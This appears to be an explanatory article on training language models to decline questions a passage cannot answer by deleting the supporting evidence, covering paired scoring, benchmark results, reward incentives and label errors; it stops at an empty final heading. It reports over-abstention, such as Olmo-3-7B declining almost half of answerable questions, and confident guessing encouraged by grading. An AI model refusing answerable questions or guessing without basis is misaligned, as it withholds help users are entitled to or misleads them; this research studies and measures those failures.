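# Training language models to decline unanswerable questions by deleting the evidence from the passage

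## Why do models answer questions a passage cannot answer?

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, following patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. One common use is reading comprehension, in which a person supplies a text, called the *context*, and a question that the model should answer from it. When the context does not contain the answer, the useful reply is some form of "I don't know" or "the passage does not say", which researchers call *abstention*. Models often give an answer instead, and nothing in the wording marks it as a guess.

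One remedy is to take a question and a passage that answers it, delete the words that support the answer, and train the model to abstain when given the edited passage. The task of declining unanswerable questions dates back to SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading test that includes questions their passages do not answer.

In many products, a search system fetches several passages and a language model answers from them, an arrangement known as *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). The search sometimes misses the passage that contains the answer. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, built a test from the wiki of the video game Minecraft, with 700 questions whose answers the wiki contained. Their search system placed the right passage among its five results for 91% of these questions. For most of the rest, the model presumably received text on the right subject that lacked the fact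 it needed.

### The Harrow Bridge

Take an invented passage:

> Harrow Bridge carries the coast road over the Senn. The bridge opened in 1936 and replaced a ferry. The town celebrated the bridge's fiftieth anniversary in 1986.

The question is when Harrow Bridge opened. The second sentence of the passage states the year, and the third lets a reader work it out from the fiftieth anniversary in 1986. Both sentences are *evidence*. Joren and colleagues (2025) call a context *sufficient* if a reader can establish the answer from it and *insufficient* if not. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) summarises their work as finding that models often answer rather than abstain when the context is insufficient. Deleting only the words "opened in 1936" would leave the bridge passage sufficient, because a reader could still work out the year from the anniversary. Deleting both dates would leave a true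 *deleted context*, which still mentions the road, the river and the ferry but doesn't give the year.

The question about the opening year is now unanswerable from this text. The year still exists, and a fuller passage would supply it.

A model can sometimes state the year a bridge opened without any text, because training leaves many facts in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers call these stored facts *parametric knowledge*, or memory for short. Almost any model will answer 1937 for the Golden Gate Bridge without a passage, but no model has the opening year of an invented bridge in memory.

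Some questions have no known answer. For example, no one has counted the gulls that have landed on Harrow Bridge since it opened, so no passage could give the number. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, separates such cases from ones like the bridge's missing date. Its "answer unknown" category covers questions that stay open however much detail one adds. Deleted contexts belong under "underspecified context", the category for questions that would become answerable if the text contained more information.

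The right reply to a passage that lacks the answer depends on whether the user lets the model answer from memory. If the instruction is to answer only from the text, "1937" is a failure even though it is true. If memory is allowed, the model should abstain only when both the text and its memory fall short. Thakur and colleagues study the second case, using 300 questions about Minecraft features that the wiki documented only after March 2025, too late for the copy their search system used. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the retrieved passages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, which was given no passages, answered 8. Qwen3 32B said that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and so provided 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this last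 reply a *premise denial*, in which the model treats an item's absence from its sources as proof that the item does not exist.

### Scoring answers in pairs

Suppose a researcher puts every question to a model twice, once with the full context and once with the deleted one. Call the replies y⁺ and y⁻. Each reply is correct, wrong or an abstention. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, define the possible failures as probabilities over such *paired examples*:

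- **Over-answering** = P(y⁻ is correct or wrong): the model answers although the context is insufficient.
- **Over-abstention** = P(y⁺ is an abstention): the model declines although the context is sufficient.
- **Leakage** = P(y⁻ is correct): the model gives the right answer although the context is insufficient.
- **Pairwise accuracy** = P(y⁺ is correct and y⁻ is an abstention): the model handles both versions of the same question properly.

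If both dates are deleted from the bridge passage, answering "1941" is over-answering, and answering "1936" is both over-answering and leakage. Leakage suggests that the model answered from memory but doesn't prove it, because a lucky guess also counts as leakage, as does a year the model worked out from an anniversary sentence that a careless deletion left in place. Zhang and colleagues also report a looser pairwise score, which accepts any answer to the full context, right or wrong, as long as the model abstains when the evidence is deleted. The two scores differ widely for weak readers such as Gemma-2-2B, which gets 50.4% on the loose score and 28.5% on the strict one.

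Most earlier tests scored the two conditions separately, often on different questions, so their scores don't show how often a model handles both versions of the same question correctly. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 questions correctly from the full contexts and abstain on 80 of the 100 deleted ones. It handles both versions correctly for 80 questions if the same 20 cause both sets of failures, but for only 60 if the failures fall on different questions. In general, with separate scores *a* and *b*, pairwise accuracy (the share of questions handled correctly in both versions) can lie anywhere from *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that is negative, up to the smaller of *a* and *b*.

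Llama-3.1-70B answers 71.2% of questions correctly when given the full context and abstains on 70.8% when the evidence is deleted, but its pairwise accuracy, the share of questions where it does both, is 50.1%. Multiplying the two separate scores gives 50.4%, the rate expected if they were independent, so the model's success on one version of a question seems to have almost no bearing on its success on the other. A model that always abstains gets a perfect score on deleted contexts, and one that never abstains can do very well on full contexts, but both have a pairwise accuracy of zero.

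### How often existing models over-answer

Zhang and colleagues followed this plan to build PFaithBench, a test with 3,344 paired examples from four existing question-answering datasets. They made the insufficient contexts by replacing a supporting passage with an irrelevant one or by having a language model rewrite the passage without the answer, and people checked the results. The failures they measured occurred even though every model had been explicitly told to answer only from the contexts, not to guess, and to reply "I don't know" if the contexts were insufficient.

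The test covers 27 open models of between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. Twelve of them appear twice, once with "thinking" (the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers) and once without, which makes 39 entries. Zhang and colleagues report that 35 of the 39 entries lean clearly towards over-answering, though the averages in their table give 34. The exceptions are small or mid-sized models such as Olmo-3-7B, which declines almost half of the questions it could have answered.

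| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Correct on full context | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 8.7% | 65.3% | 33.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.2% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 50.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 76.5% | 57.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 37.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no thinking | 32.1% | 5.6% | 79.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3% | 8.6% | 78.4% | 64.4% |
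| Qwen3.6-27B, no thinking | 27.9% | 6.4% | 78.5% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 56.6% | 2.1% | 81.4% | 33.8% |

In PFaithBench, Llama-3.1-8B answers nearly half the time despite missing evidence and an explicit instruction to abstain. This seems to conflict with a result cited in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*. Setiawan (2026) tested small models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found that such an instruction works well when evidence is missing, but not when it is misleading. The most likely explanation is that deletion leaves so much of the passage in place. A passage that still names the right bridge, river and road looks far more like an answerable passage than one on another subject does.

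Memory accounts for part of the over-answering. Every model in the test leaked to some degree, and in most families the larger models leaked more. Over-answering as a whole follows size less closely. In the Llama 3 family it is 48.8% at 1 billion parameters, 48.7% at 8 billion and 29.2% at 70 billion. Another part of PFaithBench suggests that memory can strongly influence a model's answer even when the passage contains one. Some passages are altered to contradict real-world facts, and a faithful reader should still give the passage's answer. Llama-3.1-70B does so 85.5% of the time on the unaltered versions. On the altered ones it gives the passage's answer 30.3% of the time and abstains 18.6% of the time. The remaining replies, about half, are answers that the passage does not support and that probably come from memory.

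Thinking raised the over-answering rate in 10 of the 12 models tested with and without it, often by 20 points or more. With thinking on, Qwen3.6-27B gave about 3 points more correct answers on full contexts but abstained 29 points less on contexts with the evidence deleted. Thinking made Qwen3.5-9B over-answer less, and with it on, the model has the best pairwise accuracy of all 39 entries. The effect of thinking on abstention must therefore depend on how developers trained each model.

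Thakur and colleagues also found uneven results when models could use memory. They tested 27 models, 13 of which allowed thinking to be switched on or off. Without retrieved passages, thinking significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of the 13, by 14 points on average, and raised it in none. Most of the lost abstentions became premise denials, so the finding changes if premise denials count as abstentions. With retrieved passages, the effect of thinking varied by model. Neither model size nor release date was significantly associated with abstention. Compared with no search, one search returning five passages improved abstention in 38 of 40 configurations. Returning ten passages instead of five lowered it again, as did letting the model request more searches. A few related passages seem to help a model detect that a fact is missing, while a larger number gives it more material for constructing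 an answer.

### Reasoning training and the newest models

In an earlier study, AbstentionBench tested models of the GPT-4o and o1 generation. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B respectively. The reasoning versions abstained less, by 24% on average, though the comparison covers only two pairs of models, both now old. Some of the test material is directly relevant to deletion, because the researchers removed everything before the final question from mathematics and science problems. A problem about apples, for example, was reduced to "how many are left?" The reasoning models often invented the missing details and solved the resulting problem. When the researchers allowed s1.1 to reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable problems rose while its abstention stayed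 flat or fell. Similar trials with OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The written reasoning of these models frequently contained doubts that did not appear in the final answer. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, using questions with a missing premise rather than passages with the evidence deleted. They used a language model to judge whether the reasoning had recognised the missing premise, then checked whether the final reply abstained. Even after they had trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on such questions, its reasoning recognised the missing premise 77.8% of the time, while its final reply abstained 63.6% of the time. So some over-answering is not a failure of reading, because the model has already written that something is missing.

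The evidence on the strongest models of late 2026 is less direct. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests recall without a passage, so it can show how often models guess when they don't know an answer, but not how they behave when a passage lacks the evidence. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, Fable 5.1 answers about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly two thirds of those it fails to get right. *Behold Mythos!* reports a similar result for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, which ranked first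 for accuracy on an earlier version of the test but fifteenth for avoiding wrong answers where it should have declined. Leading models can evidently achieve a low rate of guessing, though not simply by knowing more.

### Rewards for guessing

The usual explanation is that grading rewards guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If *p* is the probability that a guess is right, a guess earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero. Given the bridge passage without its dates, a model might answer 1934 because many steel road bridges date from around then. That guess has perhaps a 5% chance of being right, which still gives it a higher average score than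 abstaining. If a wrong answer lost a point, a guess would earn *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, points on average, and guessing would score better than abstaining only when the model was more likely right than wrong.

Kalai and colleagues apply the argument to public benchmarks as much as to training. A model that guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that declines to answer, and developers tune their models to score well. Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to questions about a passage. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers against a key and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The key usually has no entry for a justified refusal, so refusing counts as an error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may be why models answer questions the passage cannot answer,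 but they do not test it.

Reinforcement learning can make models abstain less or more, depending on which replies earn the reward. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the copies of Tülu 3 released after each stage of training and found that abstention fell after the stage with verifiable rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate partial credit for "I don't know" during this kind of training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. The tests included competition mathematics, which is quite different from answering questions about a passage. Gu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises to raise the abstention rate of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 21.1% to 63.6%.

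Verifiable rewards don't fully explain this behavior either. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the training of Llama-3.1-70B as repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce target answers, and preference training, in which it learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Neither stage uses verifiable rewards, but the model still answers 29.2% of PFaithBench's deleted contexts. In the Tülu copies, abstention improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training for most kinds of unanswerable question, but for underspecified contexts it dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any verifiable reward. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning data held too few prompts of this kind and propose adding more. Deleting the evidence from answerable examples is one way to produce many of them.

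## How is the evidence for an answer removed?

Turning an answerable example into an unanswerable one takes five steps:

1. Find the evidence for the known answer in the context.
2. Decide how much text to take out: a few words, a sentence or a whole passage.
3. Delete that text, blur it (make it vaguer) or replace it with something else.
4. Check that a reader can no longer establish the answer from what is left.
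5. Change the target reply from the answer to a refusal.

The fourth step causes most of the trouble.

The Harrow Bridge passage shows why. A simple program looks for the answer, "1936", and deletes the sentence that contains it. Two sentences remain:

> Harrow Bridge carries the coast road over the Senn. The town celebrated the bridge's fiftieth anniversary in 1986.

The program searches for "1936" once more, finds nothing and labels the question unanswerable. The label is wrong because the anniversary still gives the year, and a model trained on this example would learn to refuse a question it could have answered. An inference check would catch the mistake. A person or a language model reads the shortened passage, decides whether it supports the answer 1936 and, if it does, identifies the words that support it. Here the reader would identify the anniversary sentence, and the program would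 have to delete that evidence too.

The passage supports the answer in two independent ways. One is statement A, that the bridge opened in 1936. The other combines statement B, that the town celebrated the bridge's fiftieth anniversary, with statement C, that the celebration took place in 1986. The minimal sets of statements that establish the answer are therefore {A} and {B, C}. A deletion makes the context insufficient exactly when it removes at least one statement from every such set, so here it must remove A and either B or C. The other one can stay, because neither B nor C is enough on its own to work out the opening year. A passage that repeats itself has many such sets, and the deletion must remove a statement from each. A question that needs a chain of facts may have only one set with several members, and removing any one of them is enough.

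The last step depends on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the new target is a written reply such as "The passage does not say when the bridge opened." Reinforcement learning needs only a different scoring rule, not a written reply. Zhang and colleagues give a model +1 for abstaining on an insufficient context and −1 for any answer, right or wrong. In automated fact-checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim, the label changes to "not enough information". Several of the most careful studies of deletion come from fact-checking, so their figures apply only loosely to question answering.

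### What a search for the answer misses

Text that still establishes the answer after a deletion is *leftover evidence*. Suppose the program has deleted the sentence that gives the opening year, and the passage also contained one of these:

| Kind of leftover | Example | Would a search of the text for "1936" find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | "The ferry slip has stood empty since the bridge opened in 1936." | Yes |
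| Paraphrase | "The first cars crossed on opening day, in the summer of '36." | No |
| Arithmetic | "The town celebrated the bridge's fiftieth anniversary in 1986." | No |
| Title or metadata | A page category, "Bridges opened in 1936" | Only if the program searches the category too |

Page titles are easy to overlook because datasets often attach them automatically. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia sentences labelled with their page titles. They did not count a sentence as insufficient merely because it said "she" or "it", since readers could tell from the title who or what the pronoun meant. Deleting a name from the sentence would likewise remove little evidence if the name were also the title.

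String searches can also find the answer where there is no evidence for it. "A flood destroyed the ferry slip in 1936" contains the right year but is not about the bridge. For a yes-or-no question, there is usually no string to search for. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) describes a model trained to predict whether retrieved passages contain the fact needed for each step of a question. Its accuracy was 54.7% with training labels from string matching and 63.6% with labels from a language model acting as judge. The predictor saw only the question in both cases, so the difference came from the labels. This suggests that string matching produces worse labels, but the evidence is indirect because it measures how well another model learned from the labels, not how often they were right.

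Inference checks can also fail when the model already knows the answer from memory. If all evidence of the opening year were deleted from a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge, a language model would still answer 1937, and a program that treated a correct answer as proof of leftover evidence would discard a good example. Asking the same model the question without any passage exposes the problem. If it still answers correctly, its answer with the shortened passage is not evidence that the deletion failed. Asking the checker to point to the supporting words also helps, since there should be none.

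One also cannot assume that a model will notice missing evidence when asked to. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports that no system in the second AVeriTeC shared task, a fact-checking competition, scored above 0.1 on the classes for missing or conflicting evidence. Checking a short passage against a known answer is much easier than checking the competition's real-world claims, but the result is still a reason to have people inspect at least a sample of the passages.

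### Words, sentences or passages

The smallest useful cut removes a phrase. Deleting "in 1936" from the bridge passage leaves "The bridge opened and replaced a ferry", which is grammatical and keeps the rest of the information. Atanasova and colleagues automated cuts of this kind. They used software to label the parts of speech and grammatical structure of each sentence, then removed grammatically optional parts: prepositional phrases, subordinate clauses, and words that modify a noun or verb, including numbers. They used fixed patterns to remove parts of dates, such as the year or the day and month. When the evidence was several sentences long, they also tried removing one whole sentence.

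The method deletes text rather than replacing it because a new word has its own effects. If "1936" becomes "long ago" and the model's reply changes, the cause might be the missing year or the added phrase. A model trained on such passages could also learn to recognise the replacement. A thousand passages with "long ago" in place of a date would teach it to refuse whenever that phrase appears.

Blurring can leave a less precise answer in the passage. "The bridge opened in the 1930s" no longer gives the year but still gives the decade, so whether the context is sufficient depends on how precise an answer the question calls for. Similarly, changing "1986" to "the 1980s" in the anniversary sentence still places the opening in the 1930s.

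For the single-passage part of PFaithBench, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-32B rewrite the passages. They gave the model the passage, the question and the answer, and instructed it to go through the passage sentence by sentence, deleting any sentence that mentioned the answer and leaving the rest unchanged. It was to replace a deleted sentence only if the passage would otherwise read badly. The model also had to explain why the answer was now unknown.

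A model that followed those instructions literally would make the same mistake on the bridge passage as the simple program. It would keep the anniversary sentence because that sentence does not mention 1936. The prompt also says that the finished text must not support the original answer. A capable model might notice the conflict and remove the anniversary anyway, but doing so would go against the sentence-by-sentence rule.

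In one published example, the rewrite removes more than the answer. The question asks in what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools, and the passage refers to "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The rewrite ends this phrase at "compulsory education", which removes both the year and the only mention of Massachusetts. A model could therefore abstain correctly just because the state is missing from the text. Cutting only "in 1852" would have made the example harder and more informative. The rest of the passage lists Supreme Court cases from 1923, 1925, 1972 and 1976, any of which a model could wrongly give as the answer.

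When the context consists of several passages, the natural unit to delete is a whole passage, particularly if the dataset already marks which ones matter. HotpotQA, a collection of about 113,000 questions that each draw on two Wikipedia paragraphs, marks both the supporting paragraphs and the supporting sentences within them. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, used only the paragraph marks to build insufficient contexts because they found the sentence marks too noisy. Deleting a whole paragraph also removes any supporting sentences in it that were left unmarked, but it makes a cruder example because much unrelated text is lost too.

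Removing a paragraph also shortens the context, so a model could learn to refuse whenever there are nine paragraphs instead of the usual ten. Trivedi and colleagues therefore also removed an irrelevant paragraph from the version with sufficient evidence, so that both versions had nine. The passage swaps in PFaithBench avoid this problem because they keep the number of passages constant.

### Questions that need several facts

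Researchers call a question *multi-hop* if answering it requires connecting several facts. To answer "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?", a reader needs to know that Sam Nujoma was the first President and that Hifikepunye Pohamba succeeded him. If the passage gives each fact only once, removing either makes the question unanswerable, even if the final answer stays in the text. For example, the passage may still say that Pohamba succeeded Nujoma but no longer say that Nujoma was the first President. Someone who checked for the evidence by searching for "Pohamba" would wrongly conclude that it was still there.

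For each HotpotQA question, Trivedi and colleagues made two insufficient contexts, each missing one of the two supporting paragraphs, and one sufficient context. A model earned credit only if it classified all three correctly. *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (2026) extends the idea to a series of four contexts, ordered by how much evidence they contain. The third is the first with enough evidence to answer the question, and the fourth adds redundant support or harmless repetition. The model should abstain on the first two and give the same answer to the last two. The series can reveal a model that answers with only half of the evidence, or one that loses confidence when text is repeated.

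All of this works only if the dataset marks every paragraph that contains the evidence. If a third, unmarked paragraph also names Namibia's first President, the question can still be answered after the marked one is removed. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, avoided this problem by building their own questions. They joined simple questions from five existing datasets into chains of two to four, which workers then phrased as single questions. This produced 24,814 questions, each with a context of 20 paragraphs. Because they had assembled every chain, they knew the answer to each simple question in it.

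To make an unanswerable twin, they picked one link at random and rebuilt the context so that none of the 20 paragraphs contained the answer to that link. If the link is "Who was the first President of Namibia?", no paragraph may contain the name Sam Nujoma. This excludes the marked paragraph and any unmarked one that repeats the fact. It probably also excludes the paragraph about his successor, so the twin can lose the evidence for more than one link. The rule no longer depends on anyone having marked every relevant paragraph, but it is still a string search and would miss a paragraph that called him only "the founding president".

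One author inspected 50 examples and agreed with the label in 45. With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. The sample included both answerable and unanswerable examples, so the five disagreements are not necessarily cases of leftover evidence.

Multi-hop questions can also have shortcuts that remain after the evidence is deleted. One HotpotQA question asks for the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A model is meant to identify the author, Kurt Vonnegut, and then find the novel. But the context mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can skip the first step. If the passage naming the author is deleted, the remaining text no longer establishes the answer, so "unanswerable" is the right label. The obvious guess is still correct, though, and counts as leakage.

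Trivedi and colleagues filtered out many questions like this when they built MuSiQue. They blanked out the linking name in the later question of each pair and gave the result to trained models, along with the right paragraph and nine distractors. If the models could still find the answer, the link was not needed, and they dropped the question. Only 26.5% of the later questions passed. They also gave models the opening questions without any paragraphs, to remove those that the models could answer from memory or by guessing, and 74.5% passed. Without such filters, deleting evidence from ordinary multi-hop data will probably leave a fair number of examples in which the missing fact was never needed.

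### How often the answer survives

Atanasova and colleagues provide the most detailed human check. They shortened evidence from three fact-checking datasets and gave 3,000 of the results to paid annotators, three for each example. The annotators decided whether the remaining text still settled the claim, without using their own knowledge. If it did, they said whether the missing text was irrelevant or whether the rest of the evidence repeated it. Adding up the results by size of cut gives:

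| Text removed | Examples | Now insufficient | Removed text was irrelevant | Fact repeated elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A whole sentence | 1,200 | 977 | 156 | 67 |
| A phrase | 1,800 | 1,248 | 536 | 16 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,225 | 692 | 83 |

The sample contained equal numbers of cases in which three trained models agreed that the evidence was still sufficient, agreed that it was not, or disagreed, so these are not natural failure rates. The program also removed optional phrases without first checking which ones mattered, which explains most of the 692 irrelevant cuts. Someone who starts from the answer would avoid many of those. The 83 cases in which the fact was repeated elsewhere are more relevant here, and 53 of them come from sentences removed from one dataset, FEVER. In HoVer, whose claims need several facts from different articles, only 14 of 600 sentence removals left the fact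 repeated elsewhere, as expected when each sentence supplies a different fact.

In the same experiment, when all three models agreed that evidence was missing, the annotators agreed with them in 972 of 1,000 cases. Checking with several models would therefore produce a clean training set without human labour. Atanasova and colleagues used this method for their own training data, keeping a shortened text only if two other models judged it insufficient. Adding these examples, and some that contained distractor sentences, raised the language model BERT's score on the human-labelled HoVer cases from 58 to 75 out of 100.

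But a strict filter also discards good examples. Annotators found the evidence insufficient in 430 of 1,000 cases where all three models agreed that it was still sufficient. The models noticed a missing date 63% of the time but a missing adverb only 21% of the time. For example, one claim in the data is that Richard Rutowski "heavily revised" a screenplay. Without the word "heavily", the evidence supports only that he revised it. A filter that keeps what models already notice will keep many missing dates and few missing adverbs, so the training set will have few of the examples the models most need.

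Zhang and colleagues instead had two postgraduate students read the rewritten contexts and keep those that no longer held enough evidence for the answer. The students kept 762 of 1,000 single-passage rewrites and 791 of 1,000 rewrites of *counterfactual* material, which includes passages altered to contradict real-world facts. Zhang and colleagues present these rates as a sign that the method works. That is reasonable for a test with a final human check, because the check removes the failed rewrites.

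Nobody checked the training data this way, though it came from the same procedure. It included 1,997 single-passage examples, and if those rewrites failed as often as the ones the students read, about 475 of them still contain the answer. The multi-hop examples, which make up the other half of the data, may have fewer errors, because replacing a whole passage leaves less of the evidence behind. Even if all of them were correct, around 12% of all the refusal targets would be wrong.

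These wrong labels matter more than the same number of random errors would, because rewrites tend to fail where the answer survives indirectly, through a paraphrase or a calculation, as in the passage with the anniversary. The model loses a point each time it works out 1936 from such a passage. Repeated often enough, this penalty could teach it to abstain whenever the text doesn't state the answer outright, even when the answer can be inferred. Zhang and colleagues don't measure how much this harmed their models.

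Methods other than deletion also produce wrong labels. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, audited fact-checking examples whose supposedly insufficient evidence came from related passages and from other sentences in the cited documents. Annotators rejected 10.8% of 250 examples in one set and 3.3% of 122 in another because the text settled the claim, was ambiguous or was otherwise invalid. They agreed on whether an example was valid in 94.8% of cases, which suggests that people can judge this fairly reliably and that the larger obstacle is the cost of doing so thousands of times.

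### Deleting one line from a puzzle

Linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school students, use puzzles from which one example can be removed while leaving almost everything else unchanged. Their "Rosetta Stone" puzzles give a few phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new phrases. Each puzzle is supposed to contain everything needed to solve it. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) took 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, with an average of 16 translated examples each, and made two new versions of every puzzle. One lacked an example chosen at random, and the other lacked the example whose loss should do the most damage.

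The *Question Damage Score* of example *j*, written D_Q(*j*), measures the damage done by deleting that example. It is the number of questions that involve at least one word found in example *j* and in no other example. A question involves a word if the word occurs in the question or in its official answer. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only the third example contains *hoti*, "is". Two questions involve that word, so deleting the example should make both unanswerable. A puzzle on the Abawiri language gives phrases such as "the bird's earth" and "the child's car", and its third example is "the child's earth". Both words in that example and the grammar that joins them also appear in the first two examples, so deleting it makes no question unanswerable. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one example whose removal damaged a question, and the other seven had none.

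The two versions of each puzzle make an unusually clean matched pair because they differ by one line that anyone can inspect. It is less certain that deleting the line removes all the evidence for the answer. The score treats each word as a unit, but a word that occurs only once may consist of a stem and an ending that both occur elsewhere, and a good solver could combine them, much as with the leftover evidence of the bridge's anniversary. Majmudar and Filatova had three commercial models assess whether the damaged puzzles were still solvable, giving them the original puzzles and answers for comparison. Of the 46 puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash classified 33 as unsolvable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 28 and GPT-5.4 classified 23. Human experts would also find this hard to judge, because someone who already knows the language cannot easily tell what they could have learned from the page alone.

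The same three models then tried to solve the puzzles, with instructions to reply "N/A" wherever the examples did not suffice. Of the 106 shortened puzzles, Claude abstained on 21 that it had answered in full, Gemini on two and GPT on none. Claude abstained almost equally often after random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11), so its abstentions did not depend on how badly the deletion had damaged the puzzle. On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. Equal scores prove little, since most questions in a damaged puzzle remain answerable and Gemini may have failed the others both times. On seven puzzles, though, the score rose, from 70% to 90% for Cherokee. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of that may be chance. The puzzles and their solutions are also public, and a model trained on them could supply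 the missing word from memory.

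## What does training on deleted contexts change?

In ordinary fine-tuning for reading comprehension, every passage contains the answer. Suppose the question is when the Golden Gate Bridge opened, and the passage gives the year as 1937. One model finds the year in the passage. Another ignores the passage and recalls the year from memory. Training cannot tell them apart, because the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) depends only on the probability a model gives to the target answer:

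loss = −log P(answer | question, full context)

A model that gives the correct answer, "1937", a probability of 1 has a loss of zero, however it arrived at the year. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about fact-checking in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. Ordinary training never penalizes a model that would keep its verdict without the evidence, they argue, because the training contexts always include the evidence.

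A model can also skip the passage without relying on memory. Atanasova and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on FEVER, a set of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia sentences, could judge a claim from its wording alone.

*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries* arranges contexts in order of how much evidence they contain and trains Qwen2.5-3B on 2,400 multi-hop questions. After training on sufficient contexts only, the model never abstained on the insufficient ones in the series, and it gave unsupported answers to 77.8% of a separate set of unanswerable examples. Adding insufficient contexts to the training reduced that rate to 9.5–16.3%, depending on which of three methods taught the model to abstain. With the best method, the model also refused 23.4% of answerable questions. These figures come from one small model and one training run, but the gap between training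 with and without insufficient contexts is far larger than the differences among the methods.

### The lowest loss a model can reach without reading

Training on paired examples adds a term for the deleted context:

paired loss = −log P(answer | question, full context) − log P(refusal | question, deleted context)

A model that ignores the context sees the same question both times, so it has to give the same probabilities both times. A short calculation shows how much this costs. Suppose the model knows every answer from memory. It gives the correct answer probability *p* and the refusal probability *r*, and the two cannot add up to more than 1. If *a* is the share of training examples with a full context, the average loss per example is

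L = −*a* log *p* − (1 − *a*) log *r*

Probability spent on any other reply is wasted, so the best choice has *r* = 1 − *p*. Setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives *a*/*p* = (1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*), and therefore *p* = *a*. The lowest possible loss is then

H(*a*) = −*a* log *a* − (1 − *a*) log(1 − *a*)

This quantity is the *entropy* of the mixture, a measure of how unpredictable it is whether the next example calls for an answer or a refusal. In natural logarithms it takes these values:

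| Share of answerable examples, *a* | Lowest average loss for a model that ignores the context |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 |

A model that reads the context can answer the full versions and refuse the deleted ones with near certainty, so its loss can approach zero at any value of *a*. Its advantage over the model that ignores the context is greatest when there are equal numbers of full and deleted contexts (*a* = 0.5). An even split isn't necessarily the best in practice, and finding the best share requires experiments.

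The calculation relies on every question appearing with both the full and the deleted context, in the same proportion, so that the question alone gives no clue about whether to answer or refuse. If all the full contexts came with questions about bridges and all the deleted ones with questions about ferries, a model could answer the first group, refuse the second and reach a loss near zero without reading the passages.

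Paired training still permits shortcuts that use the context without understanding it. A model might rely on the passage's length, or refuse whenever no sentence repeats the words of the question. Word matching could work quite well on FEVER, where Atanasova and colleagues report that claims share 69% of their words with the evidence when it supports them, but only 54% when there is not enough information.

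Leftover evidence also weakens the argument. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and 12% of the deleted contexts still establish the answer, roughly the error rate estimated earlier for Zhang and colleagues' training data. A model that reads perfectly and treats all sufficient contexts alike then cannot get its loss below about 0.19. A model can get a lower loss only by distinguishing the mislabelled contexts from the full ones, for example by refusing whenever the answer is implied rather than stated.

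### Deleting the evidence from FEVER

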